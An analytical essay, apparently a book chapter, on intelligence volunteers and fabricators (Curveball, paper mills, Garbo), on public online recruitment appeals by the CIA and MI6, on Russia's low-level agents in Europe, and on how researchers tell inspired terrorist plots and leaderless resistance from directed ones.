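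Many fabricators fail quickly. Serov describes an Austrian who, in 1957, offered to get films of new American weapons from a US headquarters in West Germany. The GRU paid for his trip, and he returned with pictures of equipment that had already appeared in newspapers and magazines. Another man, V, offered information on missile sites near Copenhagen in December 1959. Moscow found he had already sold poor reports to Soviet officers in France and told the Copenhagen office not to meet him. When he came back a year and a half later, an officer there talked to him anyway.

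A volunteer who believes his own story will not show signs of lying, so officers have to check the facts. Serov mentions visitors who brought Soviet embassies drawings of weapons they claimed to have invented, but who knew little about them when questioned. He took their ignorance as a sign that counterintelligence had sent them, though some may have been cranks. A deluded volunteer can still have real access. Michael Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 1961 and later insisted that he was the son of the last tsar, supplied leads that helped expose George Blake, a Soviet agent inside MI6.

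Like a planted volunteer, someone who exaggerates can pass checks on his identity and job, until the officer asks about things he hasn't seen. The officer has to find where the volunteer's first-hand knowledge ends, which is difficult without meeting him.

### Curveball's story

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned him and gave the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, which handled human sources for the Defense Intelligence Agency. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent almost 100 reports from him to other American agencies.

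He said that Iraq had put biological weapons plants on vehicles to hide them from UN inspectors. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for weapons after the American-led invasion, he claimed that Iraq had built seven such plants and that three had begun production. He gave six locations and named the engineers. He also claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers.

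The BND would not let the Americans question Curveball, telling them that he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him to help establish whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The medical results were inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover.

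No American agency took responsibility for checking Curveball himself. Defense HUMINT officials thought their service's job was only to pass on his reports, and that the analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge whether the reports were consistent and technically possible, but they could not tell from them whether he had been where he said he had.

### How one man came to look like several

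Until 2000, American agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002, they stated with "high confidence" that it had them, in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment for senior officials. The estimate attributed its claim about the mobile plants to multiple sources, but about a hundred of the reports came from Curveball and only three came from other people, one from each.

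One of the three people had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service judged him a fabricator, and Defense HUMINT issued a warning in May 2002. But it did not recall his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember that the warning applied. They began using the report again in July. Another of the three, also an asylum seeker, took back his claim in October 2003.

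The other confirmation was also weak. Satellite images showed that places Curveball described existed, which proved at most that he had seen them. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed mobile fermentation, but these did not show that Iraq had built anything. The CIA also wrote in a December 2002 memorandum that American contractors had replicated his design and that it worked. Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, thinks this claim raises unresolved questions. Even a working copy would show only that such a plant was possible.

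This kind of miscounting can make analysts overconfident. Suppose they start out thinking the plants are as likely to exist as not, and that an honest source's report is three times as likely if the plants exist. Four independent reports raise the odds to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If only one of the four carries any information, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. Curveball's hundred reports cannot count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence, because they all depended on whether he was telling the truth.

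His story of hidden biological weapons plants also helped persuade some CIA analysts who had doubted that Iraq held large stocks of chemical weapons. A reader could then have taken the chemical assessment as further evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, although it rested partly on the same story.

### Why the doubts did not stop him

Several people doubted Curveball well before the war. By early 2001 the BND was reporting that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. The same year, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images of one site showed a wall across the path his trailers were supposed to take. American analysts dismissed this, speculating that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive them.

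That idea had some basis, because Iraq had deceived inspectors before, and in 1995 American agencies had learned that they had badly underestimated its biological programme. But the analysts also treated failed searches for the mobile plants as evidence that Iraq had hidden them well, so no failed search could count against Curveball's account.

In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it believed much of Curveball's reporting but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn a representative of Germany's BND had lunch with the CIA division chief who handled relations with the BND. According to the division chief, the representative said that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this in public. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the United States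 had other good sources.

The disagreement was sharpest at a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002. A group chief from the same division argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. She pointed out that his information had improved markedly over time, and that he had supplied less of it after Germany gave him the right to stay. An analyst from the CIA's weapons centre replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported them. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the expert, and played down the objections in his written summary.

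The group chief mainly doubted Curveball himself, and the analyst's evidence about his reports did not answer that objection, because a fabricator with technical training can write a plausible report. But the group chief had also understated her case. In an email before the meeting, she wrote that Curveball probably had some access and had been "embellishing, a bit". She had mistaken a fabricator for someone who exaggerated, which may have made it easier to keep using his information.

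On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's reporting. Nine days later Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used it in a speech to the UN Security Council. Powell told the Los Angeles Times that George Tenet, the CIA's director, and Tenet's top deputies had personally assured him that the intelligence on the mobile laboratories was "solid". The division chief said he had warned Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, but neither man remembered this. Investigators later found that criticism of Curveball became milder when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the CIA.

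After the invasion, American analysts could check his story in Iraq. The people he had named as designers of the plants did not know who he was. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began. By January 2004 travel records had confirmed that he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March, and he could not explain the wall. In May, 14 months after the invasion, the CIA formally declared his reports fabricated and recalled them.

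Most of these checks required access to Iraq or to Curveball, but analysts had known about the wall since 2001. The wall could not have proved that he was lying about everything, but it was a good reason to demand an interview before relying on him, even if that meant a quarrel with Germany.

The CIA suspected that he had lied to gain asylum, and found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had directed him. In 2011 he publicly admitted inventing the story and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein, which is compatible with also wanting asylum. The BND had given him a furnished flat, language lessons and enough money to live on without working.

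### Paper mills

Fabrication can also be a business. After the Second World War, American intelligence struggled to get agents into Soviet-controlled countries, and groups of exiles offered to supply information from their home countries. Some of these groups became "paper mills" that produced large numbers of invented or embellished reports.

The Association of Hungarian Veterans, led by a former general, András Zákó, had once had real sources, but it lost most of the good ones, and the communist security services penetrated the group. Zákó eventually admitted that he could depend on at most nine people in Hungary, and his intelligence chief said that the group had no regular channels of communication there. The group compiled its reports from interviews with refugees and rewritten newspaper articles, and it invented some of the material.

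A buyer who pays such a group for each report, or judges it by how many it delivers, rewards it for writing more reports even if it has no new information. Including published material in the reports also protects the seller, because anyone who checks those parts will find they are true. If two agencies unknowingly buy from the same seller, each can mistake the other's report for confirmation of its own.

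American intelligence agencies tried to prevent this with a shared register of sources. *Interagency Source Registry* (1957), a set of Intelligence Advisory Committee papers, describes its slow progress. The committee, made up of the agencies' heads, approved the idea in July 1952, but the agencies rejected the detailed terms the following year and did not agree on a working procedure until May 1957. The FBI, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Staff did not expect to take an active part.

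Under this procedure, an agency would send the CIA a source's date and place of birth, but not his name. If these matched an existing entry, the CIA would tell both agencies. If the source was a known fabricator, the agency asking about him would receive the evidence. The CIA could also send a "burn" notice denouncing him to other American agencies and friendly foreign services. The check would be quick and would protect the source's identity, but a fabricator could evade it by giving two agencies different birth dates.

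The 1953 terms also called for an agency that dropped a fabricator to list every report based on his information, with its serial number and date. The 1957 draft left this out. Defense HUMINT made the same mistake in 2002, when it warned other agencies about the Iraqi National Congress source but left his report in circulation.

### Garbo

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who hated the Nazis, offered to spy for Britain in 1941, but British officials in Madrid turned him away. He then presented himself to German intelligence as an enthusiastic Nazi. The Germans gave him money and secret ink and sent him to England, but he went to Lisbon instead and wrote to them from there as if he had reached England.

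He had never been to Britain and relied on guidebooks, reference works and magazines. He also invented agents who supposedly worked for him. Some of his mistakes were absurd, such as his claim that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. The Germans believed him because they had few ways to check and badly wanted an agent in England.

The British were reading German intelligence messages and noticed that an apparent spy in Britain was reporting things that had not happened. When they realized he was the man who kept offering to help them, the messages became better evidence of his good faith than anything he could have given them. They brought him to England in 1942 and gave him the code name Garbo.

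Pujol and his British case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network of more than two dozen agents, and the Germans paid its expenses. Britain also controlled the other German agents in the country, so their reports could support his. In June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, Pujol told the Germans that the main attack would come near Calais. They kept strong forces there for weeks, though the Allies had also used many other deceptions to make them expect an attack there. Pujol received the Iron Cross from Germany and an MBE from Britain.

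In Lisbon he was an ordinary fabricator, except that he wanted to harm his customer. Once the British controlled him, he had the advantages of a planted agent, because officers could mix his inventions with true information and learn from intercepted messages whether the Germans believed them.

### Which checks worked, and when

| Source | What exposed the invention | When |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian with films | GRU officers looked at the film | After they had paid for his trip |
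| V | Moscow checked its records | After officers in France had paid him |
| Hungarian veterans' group | Its leaders admitted how few sources they had | US agencies cut it off by the mid-1950s |
| Iraqi National Congress source | The CIA and a foreign service assessed him | Within about three months, but analysts used his report again |
| Curveball | Interviews in Iraq, travel records and direct questioning | About four years after his first reports |
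| Pujol | The Germans never found out | |

The quickest checks used evidence the source did not control, such as published photographs or another office's records. The Germans had little such evidence in Britain because their other agents there were also under British control. The Americans had more independent evidence in Curveball's case, but they used the satellite images to support his story and explained away the wall that contradicted it.

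## Public online invitations to volunteer secrets

Oleg Penkovsky and Adolf Tolkachev both had trouble reaching Western intelligence. Some services now make themselves much easier to find. The CIA and MI6 publish films and messages online that invite people in countries such as Russia, China and Iran to get in touch, so those who reply are solicited volunteers.

A case officer normally chooses whom to approach, but an intelligence service that publishes an invitation does not know who its candidates are until they write. The service tries to make contacting it easier and less frightening, then sorts the replies.

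In *From shadows to screens*, Schrijver and Wielders (2026) call this sequence a "digital funnel", after the marketing term for the way a large audience shrinks to a few buyers. They studied two campaigns, neither of which sought long-term spies. In one, "I Want to Live", Ukraine's military intelligence service invites Russian soldiers to surrender. In the other, the Dutch military police looked for Eritreans who could testify about people smugglers in Libya.

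The Dutch campaign, which ran for three and a half weeks in October 2024, shows the steps. The police placed video advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and anyone who watched one for at least three seconds was later shown a second. Both linked to a page where an Eritrean witness described dealing with the police. People who made contact reached a small front office, which interviewed them and separated ordinary witnesses from those who needed protection and those who would only inform anonymously. Watching a video or asking a question required very little trust in the police. Witnesses needed much more before they gave a statement, but by then they had spoken to someone and knew what would happen next.

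### The campaigns

The CIA tried to reach Russian insiders through social media in 2023, according to Newser's *MI6 Rolls Out Dark Web Portal to Recruit Russian Spies* (2025). In October 2024 it extended the effort to China, Iran and North Korea, citing its earlier success with Russians (Daily Sabah's *CIA releases Mandarin videos to lure Chinese officials into spying*). The 2024 videos contained only text, and the CIA was pleased enough with the response to make something more ambitious.

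On 1 May 2025 the CIA released two short dramatized films in Mandarin. According to ABC News (2025), one follows a senior official and the other a junior staffer, both of whom have seen colleagues "disappear". One of them says, "I must have a backup plan," and both contact the CIA at the end. In a statement quoted in Denver7's *CIA targets Chinese officials with Mandarin-language recruitment videos*, CIA director John Ratcliffe said the films were "aimed at recruiting Chinese officials to steal secrets".

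Three more appeals followed early in 2026. In January the CIA published a two-minute video of instructions for people with information on China's government, military or economy. A film released on 12 February is about a mid-level Chinese officer who watches political loyalists replace qualified commanders. On 24 February the CIA addressed Iranians in Farsi, while President Trump was considering military strikes and students in Tehran were protesting. The agency told them it "hears you and wants to help", according to the Associated Press' *CIA offers tips to potential informants in Iran* (2026).

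MI6 opened its own portal on the dark web, a part of the internet designed to hide its users' identities, on 19 September 2025. The portal is called Silent Courier, according to the British government's announcement, *New dark web portal launched to recruit spies to support UK security*. Richard Moore, the departing head of MI6, presented it in a speech in Istanbul. He appealed to disaffected Russians in particular, as Dunton (2025) reports in *MI6 boss courts Russian informers in final speech*. Torre News' *Brit spooks turn to dark web to cultivate Russia spy network* (2025) says MI6 was inspired by a CIA campaign that Moscow had ridiculed.

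The most recent appeal concerns Cuba. On 23 October 2026, Cuba's deputy foreign minister, Carlos Fernández de Cossío, responded to the US appeal by calling the CIA an organization of state terrorism, according to CGTN's *Cuba slams CIA's record following US recruitment appeal* (2026).

### Whom the films address

The Chinese films are for people who already have access and have begun to doubt their superiors. In the 2025 films, a senior official has the most to fear from a purge, and a junior staffer has seen what happens to people above him. The officer in the 2026 film is disgusted by corruption and worried about his young family. He says he cannot let "these madmen" shape his daughter's future, according to the translation in *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video* (Cohen, 2026).

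All three characters have a respectable reason to betray their government. In *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*, a CIA official tells CBS News that the 2026 film contrasts elites who care about their bank accounts with citizens who want what is best for China. NE Global's *MI6 launches new dark web portal* quotes Moore making a similar appeal, inviting listeners to "choose a different future for yourself, for your family and for your country". Someone who accepts this argument can see himself as loyal to his country and disloyal only to the people running it. Nathan Laatsch reasoned in much the same way.

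The CIA also times its appeals. It released the film for officers soon after Xi Jinping removed China's top general, and by then investigators had pursued or ousted more than 20 senior officers since 2023. In the critical-path model, the purge is the stressor, and the film directs viewers to an agency that wants their secrets.

As the press describes them, the films don't mention money, and Geo News' *CIA publishes recruitment video seeking informants from China* notes that the January video did not mention a reward. But volunteers do ask for money. Mark Fowler, who worked on Iran and Iraq during 22 years at the CIA, listed it among Iranian volunteers' main motives in a podcast interview summarized in Gooya News' *Former CIA officer reveals how spies are recruited inside Iran* (2026). He also listed hatred of the government, worry about children's futures and wanting a way out if they faced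 arrest. Some had seen colleagues arrested or killed and treated the CIA as insurance, much like the "backup plan" in the film. Many first demanded a million dollars or immediate passage to America. The CIA usually refused, and then the real negotiation began.

### Whether the appeals work

An appeal could reach a huge audience but draw few messages, or draw many messages but none from a useful source. Even without producing a source, it could harm the target state by making officials suspicious of one another. The published figures mainly cover audience size.

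| | CIA appeals | "I Want to Live" | Dutch call for witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | About 900,000 views of the 2024 videos; over 5 million views of the May 2025 films in a day | 50 million website visits by October 2025 | Over a million people saw the advertisements; over 5,000 clicks |
| Messages | "More and more", with no figure | 52,000 applications | "Numerous" potential witnesses, with no figure |
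| Useful results | "New sources", with no figure | More than 400 confirmed surrenders and defections | Enough witnesses to begin building case files |
| Distrust inside the target | Not measured | Not measured | Not an aim |

The CIA's audience figures come from an official who spoke to Bloomberg for *CIA Boosts Social Media Campaign to Recruit Chinese Officials* (2025) and from Stars and Stripes (2025). The other two columns come from Schrijver and Wielders, who relied on the organizations that ran the campaigns.

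View counts are weak evidence of whether the CIA reached the right people. China blocks most large American social media platforms, so many viewers may have been journalists, emigrants or curious foreigners. The CIA replies that China's internet "wall" has gaps. Ukraine's figures are more informative because they at least show where the visits came from. Of the 50 million visits, 43 million came from Russia.

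They also show how few of the people who see an invitation can end up acting on it. The Ukrainian campaign had roughly 960 website visits for each application, and 130 applications for each confirmed surrender, though its staff say the true number of surrenders is higher. These ratios would not apply to spies, because a soldier who surrenders needs no special access and wants to leave as soon as he can, while a useful source may have to stay in his job for years.

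The CIA told CBS News that its earlier Mandarin videos had "inspired new sources", and that more people who knew about China were volunteering through its dark-web site. An official told Cohen that the videos had led to the recruitment of sources inside China. Only the CIA can know whether this is true, but it also has reasons to exaggerate. Potential volunteers will feel safer if they think others have already come forward, and Beijing may waste effort looking for sources who don't exist. Even if more people are volunteering, the purges could be the reason, with the videos only showing them how to make contact.

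The official also argued that the CIA would not keep making videos if they did not work. This is weak evidence, because a video costs very little compared with the value of one good source. The campaign would be a great success if five million views produced a single source as good as Tolkachev, so the CIA could sensibly continue even if it had found nobody yet. MI6's decision to copy the idea is slightly better evidence, since a close ally may well have heard how the American campaign was going.

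Chinese accounts are no more reliable. In the state newspaper Global Times, *From military targets to businesses, CIA is aiming to leave almost nothing* (2026) repeats the security ministry's claim to have dealt CIA networks a "fatal blow" and says that internet users mock the appeals. Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025) also found that many Chinese people thought the films unappealing. But the CIA needs only a handful of officials, and an official who was tempted would have good reason to join in the mockery.

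The videos have probably produced some sources, but nobody outside the CIA can say how many, how good they are, or whether they would have volunteered anyway.

The effect on trust is harder still to judge. After both the 2025 and 2026 films, Beijing promised to take measures against "infiltration and sabotage", but it has not said what it has done in response. If it watches its officials more closely, it may lose time and good staff, as the CIA did when it searched for a Soviet agent in its own ranks. Closer surveillance would also endanger the CIA's existing sources.

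Ukraine pursues both aims openly. Schrijver and Wielders classified 192 posts that the "I Want to Live" channel published on Telegram, a messaging app, during Ukraine's 2024 offensive in the Kursk region. Just over half either shamed the Russian authorities or exploited divisions inside the army, while only 14% mainly promoted the project and its sister service for finding missing soldiers. One post repeated an unconfirmed rumour that regular troops were leaking the positions of Chechen units to Ukraine. A soldier who believed it might trust his comrades less, even if he never considered surrendering.

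### Costs and dangers

An open invitation attracts people with nothing to offer. Suppose 10,000 people reply and 20 of them have useful secrets. A first check that passes 80% of the useful people and 5% of the others leaves about 515 people to examine, 16 of them useful. Fabricators who want money or a visa will try hardest to stay in that group. The Dutch team found that some callers only wanted to extract information, and one member said that handling more callers just meant putting more people "behind the phone".

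The target state can reply too. It can send many planted volunteers with little effort and see which of them the CIA believes, whereas to plant Zhomov the KGB had to work out where an American officer would be. The CIA has particular reason to doubt replies from Cuba because of its experience with double agents there.

The people who respond face the greatest danger. According to Schrijver and Wielders, Russian intelligence has set up false Telegram bots and websites that imitate the Ukrainian campaign and divert would-be defectors to the Russian state. Laatsch and Toebbe fell into similar traps, but only because a foreign government gave their offers to the FBI. A service that can copy the invitation can trap people without a tip from another government. Some people also expose themselves, as a few did by writing publicly under the Dutch advertisements that they knew more.

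A flaw in a shared communication system can expose everyone who uses it. Over about two years from late 2010, China dismantled the CIA's network in the country and arrested or executed at least 20 informants. Time's *CIA Videos Seek to Recruit CCP Spies* attributes this largely to mistakes in the CIA's covert communications. Those informants had not answered public videos, but people who do answer them also depend on a system whose security they cannot check. Someone who walks into an embassy also takes a large risk, but doesn't usually endanger strangers who did the same elsewhere.

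### Russia's low-level agents

Russia also recruits helpers online, but mostly for tasks that require no secrets. The EBU's *Playing with fire* explains that many experienced Russian officers had to leave Europe after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia's services turned to amateurs they could hire through Telegram. Officials and journalists call these people low-level or disposable agents. By February 2026, the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, and its partner GLOBSEC had counted 151 known incidents in Europe in four years (ICCT, 2026).

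Not all of these agents volunteered. A person who answers an open offer of work is a solicited volunteer, while a person whom operatives pick out and approach is a recruited source. *Putin's secret terror in Germany* (Urbancik, 2025) describes Russian operatives who watch pro-Kremlin channels for likely candidates, sometimes choosing them because of a click or a "like". A recruited source may also be unwitting. A German security official told OCCRP for *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* that low-level agents often do not know whether they are working for organized crime or a secret service.

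The fullest data come from *Russia's low-level agents* (2026), in which Bart Schuurman of Leiden University studied 145 people active between 2022 and 2025. They were mostly men, typically in their mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were heavily overrepresented. Some may have been easier to reach in Russian, and some were poor. The Moscow Times' *You attacked the home of a very high ranking individual in Britain* (2026) says that hardship and displacement have left Ukrainian refugees especially exposed to recruitment, and that Russia benefits both from their work and from their arrests, which discredit other refugees.

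Their work included arson, sabotage and other disruption. In Poland, the authorities said refugees from Ukraine and Belarus had agreed to install hidden cameras at railway hubs, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Intelligence Recruits Refugees and Migrants in NATO Countries for Espionage*.

Handlers may start with a small request, as case officers have long done. The Moscow Times describes a recruit in Britain whose online contact, "El Money", first had him put up posters and spray graffiti in the autumn of 2024. It also links his recruitment to fires aimed at Keir Starmer, then the prime minister.

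Schuurman found that the agents work under hierarchical, compartmentalized networks. Russian intelligence officers seem to use handlers and intermediaries so that Moscow can deny involvement, though careless officers sometimes left direct links to themselves. The agents are less independent than the volunteers who answer a CIA film, because they are at the bottom of an organization, even when they cannot see the rest of it.

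They are also reused more often than their nickname, "disposable agents", suggests. More than a third of those in the Leiden data took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in more than one country (Schuurman, 2026, *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*). An earlier draft, *Russia's disposable agents*, covered 127 people and also found frequent reuse. Euronews (2025), however, reported that Russia discards such agents after a mission and rarely uses them again.

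The share may overstate reuse among low-level agents in general, because those who take part in more operations have more chances to be identified. If a third of the known agents did two operations each, the rest did one, and every operation carried the same risk of exposure, then only a fifth of all agents, known and unknown, would have done two. But investigators may also have missed some earlier operations by the people they caught, which would make the share too low. Either way, reuse does not look rare.

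These agents mainly lacked authorized access. They could burn a building or watch a railway but could not copy documents from a defence ministry. Hans Jakob Schindler of the Counter Extremism Project told Euronews that such agents know little about how Russian intelligence is organized, so they have little to reveal if arrested. This suits a service that expects to lose some of its helpers, and it lets Russia tolerate many failures, while the CIA must worry that a single false volunteer could mislead it for years.

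Equipment can make up for a little of the missing access. In September 2025 Dutch police arrested a 17-year-old boy in Rotterdam. He is accused of using a device that intercepts wireless networks to spy on law enforcement organizations in The Hague for Russian agents who had recruited him on Telegram (Warrell and Miller, 2026). He could have used the device without having a job in any of the buildings.

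## Inspired attacks and leaderless resistance

Russia's low-level agents take instructions from a handler, even when they do not know whom he serves. Some violent movements also gain helpers who take no instructions and may never contact anyone in the movement. Like a solicited volunteer, such a person responds to an appeal addressed to nobody in particular, but he plans his own attack. Researchers call these attacks "inspired" and attacks ordered by an organization "directed."

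The Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, has used both. In February 2016 its magazine Dar al-Islam described three levels of involvement, from attacks that its top leaders organized and ordered to isolated actions, according to *Foreign Terrorist Attacks by the Islamic State, 2002-2016* (2017). Between these extremes, someone guides the attackers from a distance.

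| What the organization supplies | Directed | Remotely guided | Inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Set by its leaders | Set by propaganda and a personal contact | Set by propaganda |
| Target | A specific one | Advice or approval | At most a broad category |
| Training | Often in person | Advice by message | None in person |
| Money and equipment | Usually some | Sometimes some | None |
| Timing | Set by its planners | Sometimes agreed with the contact | Left to the attacker |

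IS directed the November 2015 attacks in Paris, which killed 130 people, from Syria and smuggled some of the attackers into Europe among refugees. Rakhmat Akilov, who drove a truck into a crowd in Stockholm in April 2017, had guidance from IS members through an encrypted messaging app. The driver who killed 86 people in Nice in July 2016 appears to have been inspired by IS. The group claimed him, but investigators found no sign that he had been in contact with it.

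Remote guidance is still common. DIIS's *The Islamic State's Khorasan Province* (2025), a Danish report on the IS branch based in Afghanistan, traces seven plots in Europe between 2020 and 2024. The branch typically made contact online with sympathizers already living in Europe, then guided their planning.

A directed attack may be ordered by lower-ranking members of an organization rather than its top leaders. The Norwegian researchers Thomas Hegghammer and Petter Nesser divide the links between attackers and organizations into six types. Vridar's *Alternative View* (2016) explains that they separate people who trained with the organization and took orders from its top leaders, as the September 11 hijackers did, from those whose orders came from lower down. ICCT's *Caliphate Soldiers and Lone Actors* (2019) describes a period when lower-ranking IS members were involved in several plots against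 the West while the leaders' public statements were still reluctant.

### Where leaderless resistance came from

Leaderless resistance is a strategy in which individuals and small cells act for a shared cause without a chain of command. PONARS Eurasia's *The Boston Bombings* reserves the term for movements that deliberately organize this way. A lone attacker is not necessarily an example, because he may have had orders or no movement behind him.

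Ulius Amoss, an American who had served in the OSS, devised the strategy to use against the Soviet Union. In the 1950s he ran a private intelligence organization, and he thought the CIA was getting people killed in Eastern Europe. The CIA was supporting hierarchical resistance groups there, and communist security services kept penetrating them. "We do not need 'leaders'; we need leading ideas," Amoss wrote. He wanted the United States to spread ideas that would lead people to resist on their own.

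Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan member who later became a neo-Nazi, adapted the strategy for use against the American government. His essay *Leaderless Resistance* (Beam, 1992), written in 1983, credits Amoss and dates Amoss's first article on the subject to April 1962. Amoss had died in November 1961, and the 1962 article was a rewritten version of a 1953 text. *'Leaderless Resistance'*, a history of the concept, traces the idea among American extremists to Joseph Tommasi's National Socialist Liberation Front in the early 1970s, but credits Beam with the first comprehensive definition.

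Beam argues mainly that hierarchies are vulnerable to informers, since an informer can expose everyone below him and often people above him too. Communist parties had reduced this danger by working in separate cells, but a headquarters still directed and paid for the cells, and Beam's movement had neither the money nor the outside support to copy them. He proposed cells that reported to nobody. He thought they would still work toward the same goals because people with the same outlook would follow the same news and react to it in similar ways.

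A simple calculation shows why this appealed to him. Suppose each of 100 members has a 2% chance of becoming an informer. If one informer can expose everybody, the organization has a 13% chance of surviving. If all 100 act alone, the authorities can expect to catch two, and if they work in separate cells of five, about ten. The calculation leaves out people the police catch for other reasons, which probably happens more often to untrained people working alone.

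Beam's historical example does not support his claim about coordination. He says that the committees of correspondence, which opposed British rule in the American colonies, used similar tactics without central direction. But the committees wrote to one another, and the colonists later set up a congress and an army.

### The critics

Beam himself called leaderless resistance "a child of necessity". In *Leaderless resistance today*, the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel (2003) calls adopting it "an admission of failure" because it is a last attempt to keep a struggle alive against overwhelming opposition. Political change requires people to organize and make decisions, and a movement without leaders has no means of doing either.

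Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) campaigned against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals. In December 2002, Huntingdon's insurer dropped the company after a campaign of harassment. SHAC said it did not organize illegal acts or know who was behind them, but Garfinkel thinks it only looked leaderless. Somebody was running its websites, distributing confidential documents and telling supporters when and where to protest.

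The Earth Liberation Front (ELF), a radical environmental movement, was much closer to Beam's model. Anyone could act in its name by following three published guidelines, one of which required precautions against harming people or animals. Its supporters caused well over $100 million in damage, including $12 million at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, in 1998. Garfinkel's chronology of ELF attacks lists no concessions from its targets, while his chronology of SHAC's campaign lists several. SHAC pressured one company through its investors, bank and insurer, a strategy that required somebody to choose the next target.

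A leaderless movement is also hard to stop, because nobody can commit its members to a ceasefire. The leaders of a hierarchical group can negotiate one and order members to observe it, and Garfinkel notes that some groups, such as the IRA, have largely moved beyond terrorism. Without leaders, nobody can turn scattered attacks into a larger campaign either. The al-Qaeda strategist Abu Musab al-Suri, who proposed a similar approach for jihadists, expected individual attacks only to wear down the enemy before an open struggle for territory.

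Despite these criticisms, the strategy can be rational for a movement too weak to use any other. It may also have advantages besides secrecy. Joosse (2014), in *Leaderless Resistance, Radical Environmentalism, and Asymmetrical Warfare*, argues that the ELF gained supporters by asking them to agree on very little. An anarchist and someone who cared only about forests could both act in its name without settling their other differences. However, Joosse found that the ELF's spokespeople struggled to get its message across in the mainstream media.

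Leaderless resistance also offers only limited protection against informers. The people who burned the Vail resort belonged to a group whose members knew one another, and when one of them became an informer, the FBI was able to arrest many of the others in 2005 and 2006. The strategy had protected only the ELF supporters outside the group.

### Counting directed and inspired plots

In *Assessing the Islamic State's Commitment to Attacking the West* (2015), Hegghammer and Nesser examined IS-related plots in Western Europe, North America and Australia from January 2011 to June 2015 to test how far IS relied on sympathizers. They found that more plots involved only sympathizers than involved returned foreign fighters, and concluded that IS did not appear to be mounting centrally directed operations. Oxford Analytica's *Sympathisers feed Islamic State threat to West* reports that sympathizers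 carried out about two attacks a month from mid-2014, most of them small.

The Paris attacks happened a few months later. Hegghammer and Nesser had warned that IS had the resources to do more, so they were not exactly wrong. But a large directed attack can take months to prepare, and until it happens or the police discover it, a researcher counting plots will see only the inspired ones.

It is also unclear how much IS's appeals added. Its spokesman, Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, called for attacks on the West in September 2014, the same month the United States and its allies formed a coalition against IS. Some later attackers may have been reacting to the war and would have acted without his speech.

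The most useful recent figures on the balance between directed and inspired plots come from the Danube Institute's *Europe's Jihadi Migrants* (2026). The report, from a conservative Hungarian think tank, focuses on a different question and argues that migrants are greatly overrepresented in jihadist terrorism. For the report, the criminologist Simon Cottee examined 221 plots in Europe between May 2015 and May 2025. According to Brussels Signal's *Migrants involved in 45 per cent of European jihadi plots* (2026), 100 of them involved at least one person born and brought up outside Europe. Cottee attributes 79% of these 100 plots to "self-starters" inspired by IS, and 9% to IS operatives who had travelled to Europe from the Middle East.

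The 100 plots killed 279 people, and two attacks probably account for most of the deaths. By Cottee's definition, both Paris and Nice should be in the set, since two of the Paris bombers had come from Iraq and the Nice driver had grown up in Tunisia. If so, Paris accounts for 47% of the deaths and Nice for 31%, which leaves 63 deaths for the other 98 plots. Directed attacks therefore killed far more people per plot, but the Nice driver, who was an inspired attacker, killed more people than the other 98 plots combined. An average for either type would depend heavily on a single event.

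Directed plots also seem more likely to fail before anyone is hurt. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023) describes a Norwegian dataset that includes foiled plots as well as attacks. Counting only attacks would miss 58.2% of the activity and suggest a trend towards small attacks by individuals. The foiled plots show that networks kept planning large attacks, which the authorities stopped. According to the University of Oslo's *Foiled Plots*, a case counts as a foiled plot in Nesser's chronology only if there is evidence of jihadist intent, a specified target (or a clear official statement that an attack was coming) and material preparations. A lone person who changes his mind early will usually leave too little evidence to qualify, so the dataset probably misses many abandoned inspired plots.

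The pattern seems to have continued. The Norwegian Intelligence Service's *Focus 2026* (2026) reports that European authorities prevent many attacks, and that IS-inspired individuals using simple means carry out most of the rest.

Among American spies, volunteers failed more often. The difference is probably that a volunteer spy has to contact a foreign service, which may be under surveillance or may report him, while an inspired attacker doesn't have to contact anyone. A directed attacker has to communicate with his organization and often with accomplices.

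### How researchers decide that an attack was inspired

Researchers usually code an attack as inspired when the attacker has shown support for a group and no evidence has emerged of contact between them. The category therefore depends partly on what investigators have found. In July 2016, for example, two asylum seekers carried out separate attacks in the German towns of Würzburg and Ansbach. Each at first appeared to have acted alone, but investigators found that both had been exchanging messages with IS members.

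After two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration in Sydney in December 2025, reports conflicted over whether they had received military-style training on a trip to the Philippines, according to the Washington Examiner's *ISIS's decentralization transformation still poses deadly consequences*. If they had, they would fall outside the weakest category in Hegghammer and Nesser's typology, even if nobody had told them what to attack.

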